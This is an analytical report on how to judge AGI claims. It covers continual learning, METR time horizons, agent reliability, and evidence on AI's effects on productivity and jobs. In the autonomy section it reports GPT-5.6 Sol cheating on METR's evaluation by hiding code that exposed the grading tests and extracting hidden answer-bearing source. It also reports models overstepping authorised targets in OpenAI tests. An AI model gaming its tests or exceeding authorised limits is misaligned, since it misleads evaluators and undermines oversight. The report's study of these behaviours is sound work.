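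### A six-month trial

If the phrase "continual learning" is banned, the main remaining question is whether a system does a job better after six months than on its first day, without its developer replacing it with a newly trained model. Patel's video editing would make a good test. An AI system and a new human editor could work on his interviews for six months with the same feedback. Some copies of the system could keep notes but not change their weights, and others could do both. At the end, the human editor, these copies, and a copy unchanged since the first day would all edit several new interviews. Patel would rate the results without knowing who or what had made them.

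The organisers could then delete the notes and repeat the test to see how much of the improvement depended on them. They should also check the system's other skills, such as its French, in case learning to edit better had made them worse.

In February, Patel asked Amodei about almost exactly this trial, wanting to know when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked with him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, which he called more of a 50/50 hunch, and was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, but thought that most of the economic value didn't depend on it.

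Patel's writing suggests he would expect notes alone to leave the system well behind the human editor, and updates to the weights to do better once the methods improve. O'Neill's remarks suggest that frequent updates would help with the editing but eventually damage other skills. Sutton and Javed would presumably expect any system with fixed weights to fall behind as the podcast and its audience changed. Infinite Faculty leaves open two possibilities: a combination of notes, retrieval of old documents and distillation may be enough, with cost as the main obstacle, or AI may need a design without a sharp boundary between the present context and everything before it.

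The result would affect people's views of AGI differently. Amodei told Patel that he did not believe "we're basically at AGI", so the two agree that it hasn't arrived but disagree about whether continual learning is what's missing. That question seems to matter much more to the view of Patel, who calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will become good enough at AI research to help supply the abilities it lacks. A supporter of AGI(breadth) could watch the system make no progress in six months and still say that AGI arrived years ago. A supporter of AGI(learning) would consider the same result a serious failure if the human editor had improved a great deal.

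A successful trial would create a new problem, which Chan also raises. Many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume that the model stays the same after release. If a system learned from its users for six months, it might no longer behave as it did in the safety tests it passed on the first day.

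## How far systems can work alone and how often they fail

Two of the remaining questions are about autonomy (how much a system can do without a person directing it) and reliability (how often it gets things right). A machine can have one without the other, although people often raise them together. A pocket calculator almost never makes a mistake, but it does nothing until someone presses a key. A robot vacuum cleaner can work alone all afternoon and still get stuck twice a week.

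In practice, how far a system can work alone depends partly on how often it fails, because people supervise what they don't trust. If an agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps) ruins one spreadsheet in five, someone will have to check every one, even if the agent never asks for help.

### Three meanings of "autonomy"

"Autonomy" is as ambiguous as "continual learning". It can mean that an AI system is able to work for a long time without help, that it chooses well what to work on, or that it stays within the limits people set for it. Similarly, a homeowner who goes abroad while a builder repairs her house hopes that he can work without phoning her every hour, that he will see for himself that the roof needs attention before the paintwork, and that he won't knock down a wall she told him to leave alone.

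The evidence is strongest for long unaided work. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical projects. Its testers found that Astra could stay coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. It often managed 20 to 50 other agents at once and monitored its own experiments, stopping some and starting others. The testers compared this work to that of a junior AI engineer, who might cost $200 to $1,000 a day, and put Astra's cost at about $100 for two days.

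The testers chose Astra for this write-up because OpenAI had given them the most generous trial limits, and they also chose the projects, so their account is better evidence of what Astra can do than of how often it succeeds. Similarly, one reader suggested that they compare costs per piece of reliable finished work, including the time people spend reviewing it.

Choosing what to work on is a different ability. In that trial, people decided what to build and Astra made smaller decisions, such as when to stop an experiment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave models more of the choice by having them design new tests of AI, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Designing a good test requires working out what is worth measuring, which is much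 of what a senior researcher does.

A system can have this ability without having goals of its own, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues complained that the models lack. Most employees pursue goals their employer set. A manager who tells a new analyst to "find out why customers are leaving" has supplied the goal, but the analyst still has to decide whether to start with the complaints, the prices or the competitors.

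OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target it had authorised. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards it adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it comes from a single test that the company designed itself. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A model that overstepped 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 100 trials.

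The results for Sol also show why people need to agree on what counts as success. METR (2026) evaluated Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR concluded that its measurement of Sol's ability depended heavily on how it treated these attempts to cheat. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication and allowed it to include this result.

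Two people could agree about everything Sol did but disagree about whether it was reliable, if only one of them counts successes achieved by forbidden means. In the same way, a courier who is always on time because he runs red lights is reliable in one sense but not in another.

### Handing over real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The estimate for March was 23%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing complex code for inference (running a finished model for its users). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central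 to AI development.

The 46% figure combines autonomy with reliability. An agent can fail to complete a task unaided because it gets stuck and asks for help, or because it confidently submits something wrong. A researcher may lose a few minutes when the agent asks for help, but she could lose a week if she builds an experiment on a wrong result.

How useful such an agent is depends largely on how quickly people can check its work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and she does the task herself whenever it fails. If she can check the result in 15 minutes, she will spend an average of about 1.9 hours per task, saving more than an hour. If checking takes two hours, she will spend an average of about 3.6 hours and would do better to work without the agent.

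The comparison between March and October is also weakened because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As the agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks, which would make progress look slower than it is. But they may also learn which tasks the agents are good at and stop giving them the others, which would make progress look faster.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, avoided this problem by giving six recent models the same tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When Epoch graded the work by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

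An enthusiast could say that Fable does 82% of the job, and a sceptic could look at the same grades and say that it does none of the job, since an employer would not accept any of the results. Which description is more useful depends on how much work it takes to fix the results. A report that scores 82% is valuable if an editor can fix it in half an hour, but she may have to start again if the missing 18% is the main conclusion.

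The weaknesses Hong describes are closer to that second case. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

### How METR measures time horizons

Neither OpenAI's figure nor Epoch's grades show how reliability changes as tasks get longer. The best-known attempt to measure this is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with a success rate of 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon at that rate should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

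METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. It gives an AI agent the same tasks, with six separate runs at each.
3. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows the agent's chance of success falling as tasks get longer.
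4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also can't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault and the next step depends on what has already failed.

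The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. The professionals METR pays are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore means roughly that an agent has an even chance of finishing a task of this kind that would take a new contractor a working day.

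Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, she guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take that number literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

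In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, after METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's best-known figures are for 50% success, so this does not show that Astra can be trusted to finish a week's work alone.

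The growth in time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, to cover everything from one second upwards. The mixture of tasks could make an estimate wrong by a factor of two in either direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

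People fail at some of these tasks too. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for their failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. This matters for AGI(work), which requires only that a system outperform people. If an agent gets 1% of payslips wrong, a firm with 1,000 employees will have ten complaints a month. Whether that counts against the agent depends on how many complaints there were when a person did the payroll.

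### From 50% to 80%

Few employers would be satisfied with success half the time, so the horizon at a higher success rate is often more relevant. The simplest way to estimate it is to assume that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If it has a 50% chance of completing a task of length *h*, it has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long, because it has to get through two such stretches in a row. In general, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*).

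To find the 80% horizon, set this equal to 0.8 and solve for *t*. The answer is *h* multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.8, or about 0.32*h*. The same calculation works for other success rates:

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of *h* | Horizon if *h* is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 0.014 | 10 minutes |

Even on this simple assumption, if people will accept at most one failure in 100, a system that can often do a day and a half of work can be trusted with only ten minutes of work. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

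METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate would predict. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figure as 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but the measured figure was a little over an hour. At a constant failure rate, Opus 4.6 would succeed at about 94% of one-hour tasks. It succeeded at roughly 80%, so it failed about three times as often as predicted.

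This suggests that length is only part of what makes a task difficult for an AI. Someone who knows no Greek may spend a day writing an excellent report in English and still be unable to translate a five-line letter in Greek. An agent with gaps like this will fail some short tasks, which lowers its 80% horizon, and complete some very long ones, which keeps its 50% horizon high.

METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is around its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64, and failed in all six on about the same number.

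The difference matters to anyone who hopes to make an agent reliable by letting it retry. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. GPT-5 succeeded at least once on only about two thirds of tasks and failed all six attempts on the rest.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model's success rate is close to 80% across tasks of two to 30 minutes, a slight improvement could move its 80% horizon from a few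 minutes to half an hour.

### A horizon in tests and a horizon at the office

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, so the same model could have a long horizon in METR's tests and a short one in a company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is enormous. He compared data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google with estimates, extrapolated from benchmark scores, of what METR would have found for the same models. His figures put the horizon at 80% success at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine inside Google. The METR estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

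As a rough check, the constant-failure model implies that if OpenAI's agents succeed at 46% of tasks that take about three hours, their 50% horizon should be about 2.7 hours and their 80% horizon about 50 minutes. Naam's figure of 12 minutes is less than a quarter of the latter. So OpenAI's agents also seem to fail at many short tasks, as one would expect if they are good at some kinds of work and poor at others.

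But Naam acknowledges the objection that some tasks at OpenAI may be impossible. People have completed most of METR's tasks, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or speed up a program that is already as fast as it can be. If a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, however short the tasks were, and even a perfect worker's 80% horizon would be close to zero. A fair comparison would need to measure how often a good human researcher fails at the same requests.

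Naam and METR disagree less than his title suggests. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and has found that agents do worse when tasks are messy or when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Naam praises METR for working on this gap. If we use subscripts, as Chalmers would, to distinguish the horizon on tests from the horizon in office work, both sides can agree that the first is much longer.

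They could still disagree about the future. Naam mainly criticizes forecasters who extend METR's trend and conclude that AI will soon do years of research by itself. He says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply. If the office horizon keeps growing more slowly than the test horizon, success in tests will become a steadily worse guide to what agents can do at work.

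### Would more of the same training be enough?

People who agree that current systems are unreliable may disagree about why. Some think unreliability is a matter of degree, and that more training will reduce it until it hardly matters. Others think it is a sign that the systems lack some ability that more training won't supply.

Whether someone thinks AGI has arrived can depend on why they think today's models fail. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared chatbots to ENIAC, an unreliable early computer, which assumes that chatbots are already the right kind of machine and only need improvement. If today's models lack an ability that every competent worker has, the comparison fails, and a car without a steering wheel might be a better one.

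Making an agent slightly more reliable at each step could greatly improve its success on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance rises to about 90%. An observer might think the more reliable agent has a new ability, such as planning, when it only makes fewer mistakes.

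The trends fit this view. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months on real requests from researchers that take two to four hours. METR finds that the task lengths at which systems succeed 50% and 80% of the time have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

However, the two horizons do not always grow together. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. The estimates are noisy and the models come from different companies, so this is weak evidence. But it is what one would expect if AI were getting better at long tasks while still failing at some kinds of short ones.

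The 100-step calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. An accountant who mistypes one figure in 100 ends up with the wrong accounts less than 63% of the time, because she looks for the error when the totals don't match. Likewise, an agent that slips at one step in 100 but corrects nine out of ten of its slips will do about as well as one that slips at one step in 1,000. If systems are missing an ability, noticing their own mistakes is a good candidate.

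Astra clearly has some of this ability. Latent Space reports that it kept a project going for billions of tokens, which it could hardly have done without recovering from many errors. But errors are easier to notice in software, where a program crashes or fails a test, than in a report with a weak argument. That makes Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work worrying, because an agent that can't tell which of two reports is better can't tell which of its own drafts to keep. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' experiment with news sources raises a similar concern, because models stayed confident when the evidence was thin.

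Newsroom America describes a similar division in METR's November results. Models continued to improve at work that a computer can check, but they were weaker at work that needs judgement. They designed tests that nobody found useful and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason may be that companies train them with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can quickly check an answer and is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research project to pursue. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work was needed to understand them fully.

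These results don't show that models will always lack this ability. Models were once poor at programming too, and their judgement may just be taking longer to improve. The main factual question is whether training models on work that a computer can check also makes them better at work that it can't check.

A less dramatic explanation is that the models don't know enough about the organisation they are working for. The two Claude models that matched a contractor at analysing a data centre still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, but a contractor might too. To test this explanation, Epoch could give a model and a capable newcomer the same briefing. If both produced equally disappointing work, the problem would be missing context, which brings back the question of continual learning. If the newcomer did much better, missing context could not be the whole explanation.

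Researchers could test whether unreliability is a matter of degree or a sign of a missing ability by keeping a fixed set of tasks that only experts can judge, such as choosing the most promising of several experiments. They would give each new model several attempts at every task, have experts grade the results without knowing who produced them, and record which tasks the model always fails. If unreliability is a matter of degree, later models should begin to complete those tasks sometimes, and eventually nearly always. If an ability is missing, later models should keep failing them every time, even as time horizons for software tasks grow from a week to a month and beyond.

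OpenAI may already have some of the evidence. Its overall success rate doubled between March and October, but that could be because agents became much better at jobs they already did well, such as monitoring training runs. Success rates for each kind of task in both months would show whether the hardest kinds had improved as well.

Before running such a test, the two sides would need to agree on which training methods count as "more training". Otherwise, they could end up arguing over how to describe the same result. Suppose a company finds a way to train models on judgement, perhaps by having experts compare thousands of research plans, and the failures disappear. One side could say that more training solved the problem, and the other that the company had to supply the missing ability.

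## What capable AI does to output and jobs

People who agree about how long AI systems can work alone and how often they fail may still disagree about how those systems will affect the economy. One might expect mass unemployment within five years, while another expects programmers' workdays to get slightly shorter.

For a capable system to change the economy, firms have to use it and produce more as a result. The extra output then has to be large enough to affect national growth, and firms have to respond by employing more or fewer people. Someone can expect some of these steps to happen and doubt others. For example, an accountant might expect every firm in her trade to adopt AI and finish its accounts in half the time, but expect no redundancies because clients would ask for more advice.

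### Capability to adoption

A firm can adopt AI without using it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Two people could therefore agree about how many firms use AI and how much, yet still argue about whether business "has adopted AI".

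AI may be adopted slowly for reasons that have little to do with what it can do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) mention regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting a new system into existing work, and note that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to change an economy. A hospital might wait two years for its lawyers to approve a system that works well, but it might also wait because the system makes too many mistakes. The delay alone doesn't show which is the reason.

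### The other eight hours

Suppose AI can do 80% of a job's work ten times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. In a 40-hour week, 32 hours of work shrink to 3.2 and the other eight are unchanged. The whole job now takes 11.2 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would still take eight hours, so it could be at most five times faster.

A sceptic and an optimist can both accept this arithmetic, because they disagree about the other eight hours. The sceptic assumes people will have to keep doing that work, which might include meeting customers and deciding what to make. The work may even grow, since someone has to check what the AI produces. The optimist assumes AI will take over much of it too.

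| What happens to the other eight hours | Length of the whole job | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all of that work ten times faster | 4 hours | 10 times |
| AI does half of it ten times faster | 7.6 hours | 5.3 times |
| Nothing changes | 11.2 hours | 3.6 times |
| Checking the AI's work adds four hours | 15.2 hours | 2.6 times |

### Adoption to output

Software is a good place to look for such bottlenecks because researchers can count what programmers produce at each stage, from a line of code to a finished release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

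Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%. But developers contributed to only 50% more projects, and the number of releases rose by only 30%.

Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair. Demirer and colleagues could not measure releases for agents that work by themselves, so the 30% covers only the other two kinds of tool. The comparable increase in commits is 140%, still far larger than 30%.

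Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines material from the stage before with human effort. The model depends mainly on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, they replace each other fairly easily. They estimate a value of 0.25, so much more code adds little unless people also do more reviewing and testing. They describe the model as highly stylised and fitted it only to the results for the simplest tools.

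Finished software also needs users. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from downloads or the number of ratings, did not increase. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

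*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

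AI did not necessarily cause all of that increase. The main estimate is a 46% rise, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. They don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the gain was much larger in newer parts of the code than in parts begun before 2022, where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

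This company also shows what can happen to the other eight hours. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. This could mean that AI had begun to take over the checking as well, or that the company was checking less carefully.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which gives the optimist some support. But a change can cause trouble for years without being reversed, and He and colleagues stress that they did not measure how much the extra code accomplished. Tracking the company's defects, outages and maintenance costs for another two years would help settle the matter.

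Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. AI agents increased pull requests by 23%, but the number of tasks that firms finished and put into use did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

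These results predate the autumn 2026 releases, and better tools may already have moved the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that simple completion tools help only with writing code, while agents also help at later stages. They expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow if AI takes over more of those stages.

The bottleneck is partly a limit on what AI can do, since a more reliable agent would need less review. The lack of extra app use isn't such a limit, since even a perfect programmer can't give people more hours to spend on their phones.

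### Output to employment

Even if AI makes workers more productive, firms may need more of them. Suppose translators become twice as fast and their prices fall. If customers respond by ordering three times as much, agencies will need 50% more translators. If orders rise by only 50%, agencies will need 25% fewer.

It is hard to measure which of these is happening, because firms that adopt AI differ from firms that don't. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that firms that eventually adopted GitHub's AI coding assistant were growing faster than others before it launched, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have misattributed that growth to the assistant. The study instead used firms' predetermined purchasing cycles, which affect when a firm buys the tool but don't depend on how well the tool suits it. It found that demand shifted from entry-level programmers towards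 experienced people with advanced degrees or long service at the firm. The data run only to mid-2025, and the study measures changes within firms, not in the whole economy.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), published by Denmark's central bank in September, gives a clearer estimate of the effect's size. The paper projects how each firm's workforce would have grown if it had continued its trend from 2021 and 2022, then compares firms that first used AI in 2023 with similar firms that reported no use. By late 2025, the adopters' workforces had fallen about 11% further below trend than those of the other firms.

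All of that gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which ended up about 15% below trend. A firm that far below trend could still have grown, for example from 50 employees to 51 when it was on course to reach 60. The adopters hired fewer people instead of dismissing more, and the gap was much wider in occupations that AI can most easily affect.

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference, because a firm that plans to keep its workforce small may adopt AI as part of the same plan. Another reason for caution is that Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of AI agents on total employment at the firms they studied, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%.

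Young workers may be doing worse than these totals suggest. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records up to June 2026. They found that since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The researchers found no comparable gap among more experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

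But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. Both findings can be right, because a graduate who can't find a job as a programmer but becomes a site manager adds to the shortfall in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. The samples also differ, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap they found is smaller in national surveys. They present it as a description, not as proof that AI caused it.

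A dispute about whether AI is "taking young people's jobs" may be partly verbal. The phrase could mean that fewer young people work in certain occupations, that fewer have work at all, or that they make up a smaller share of the workforce. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) found that, across 41 countries, the junior share of staff fell at foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI, mainly because those affiliates employed more senior people. It found little evidence of the other two effects. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that firms using AI heavily employed about as many people in total as other firms.

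### Three schools on growth

Economists disagree even more about the overall effect. They often measure it by *total factor productivity*, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Karger and colleagues, who also surveyed economists and AI experts, divide the research into three schools according to how much human work each school thinks AI can replace.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects very little economic gain from AI in the near term. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect a moderate gain, as do Filippucci, Gal and Schief. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review theoretical models in which growth could become explosive, meaning far faster than in recent history. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu collect the arguments for and against explosive growth.

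| School | Estimated effect | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year | Most of the tasks AI can affect are of low value, or AI can't yet do them reliably |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year | Firms can profitably automate a substantial share of tasks, but AI does not take over the production of new ideas |
| Trammell and Korinek; Erdil and Besiroglu | Possibly explosive growth | AI can replace people in almost all work, including research |

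Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, compared with 5% to 14% for Aghion and Bunel's. They started from an estimate of which tasks GPT-4 could do with suitable software around it, and their range depends on how many of those tasks are worth automating and how quickly firms adopt AI.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimate a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points and emphasise another limit. If AI makes software almost free but nursing takes as long as before, people will spend a growing share of their money on nursing. Nursing then holds back growth, just as the eight hours held back the job.

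A country that gets richer today can quickly build more factories but can't quickly produce more scientists. In models of explosive growth, machines remove that limit by doing both the production and the research. Extra output then pays for more machines, which produce better ideas and still more output. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. They acknowledge that regulation, physical limits or failures to align AI with human aims could prevent it.

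The three schools disagree less than it appears from their numbers, because their estimates are partly about different systems. Acemoglu's estimate is about realistic near-term adoption, while Erdil and Besiroglu's is about a system that could replace nearly every kind of worker, so both could be right. To find out whether they really disagree, one would have to ask them about the same system in the same decade.

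They would probably still disagree about some things, such as whether a few tasks that only people can do would hold back everything else. The evidence from programmers favours the sceptics so far, since large gains in writing code have produced much smaller gains in finished software. But it can't show that the remaining tasks will always need people. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4, so more tasks should now meet Acemoglu's requirement that AI can do them reliably.

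### What a definition can settle

A definition of AGI can settle part of this dispute without new evidence. AGI(work) requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Readers could take this to mean that the systems have already replaced most workers, or only that they could replace them.

If AI counts as AGI only once it has replaced most workers, slow adoption is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived. Total employment in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, so we can reach a verdict without examining Astra's abilities. Aguilera Briones seems to have had this meaning in mind when he said that nobody could judge the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. But under this definition, a government could end AGI by banning AI from offices, even if the ban made no system less capable.

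Karger and colleagues define the term differently, as a world where AI systems *can* perform tasks better than the vast majority of workers. On that definition, slow adoption is only indirect evidence against AGI, and how strong it is depends on how quickly firms would adopt such a system. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI exists, and that if it didn't, firms would certainly not have replaced most workers by now. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that firms would not have done so even if AGI did exist, seeing that they haven't should lower her estimate only to about 47%. If she puts that chance at 20%, her estimate should fall to about 17%.

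People can still disagree about how much cost and supervision "could replace" allows. If a system must work as cheaply and reliably as a person to count as able to do a job, then an agent that needs an hour of expert review for every hour of work probably doesn't qualify. By that standard, the time programmers spend checking AI's code is evidence about whether AGI has arrived, unlike the two years a hospital spends waiting for its lawyers.

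## Measuring which questions drive the disagreement

Researchers can decide in advance how cheap and reliable an AI system must be to count as able to do a job, and then measure what people still disagree about. Karger and colleagues did this in a survey of economists and AI experts to learn why their economic forecasts differ. Respondents might disagree about when very capable AI will arrive, or about what it will do.

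### Two pairs of forecasters

Suppose Ana and Ben both expect the economy to grow by 6% a year if AI progress is rapid and by 2% a year otherwise. Ana thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, so her overall forecast is 2.4% (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2). Ben thinks there is a 50% chance, so his is 4%.

Carla and Dev both put the chance of rapid progress at 30%, and both expect 2% growth without it. But if progress is rapid, Carla expects 3% growth and Dev expects 8%, so Carla's overall forecast is 2.3% and Dev's is 3.8%.

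Ana and Ben are 1.6 percentage points apart and Carla and Dev are 1.5 apart, so the two disagreements look almost the same. To tell them apart, we can ask all four people to assume that progress will be rapid. Ana and Ben then agree, because they only disagreed about whether that would happen, while Carla and Dev are five points apart.

The chance of rapid progress is therefore a crux for Ana and Ben, who could learn a lot from watching next year's models. The same models might widen the disagreement between Carla and Dev, who would learn more from how quickly firms adopt a new system and how much it raises their output.

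### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues put questions like these to 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the economists and AI experts invited completed it, so the respondents may not be typical. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, but not the other groups' results.

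Everyone read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days. Self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
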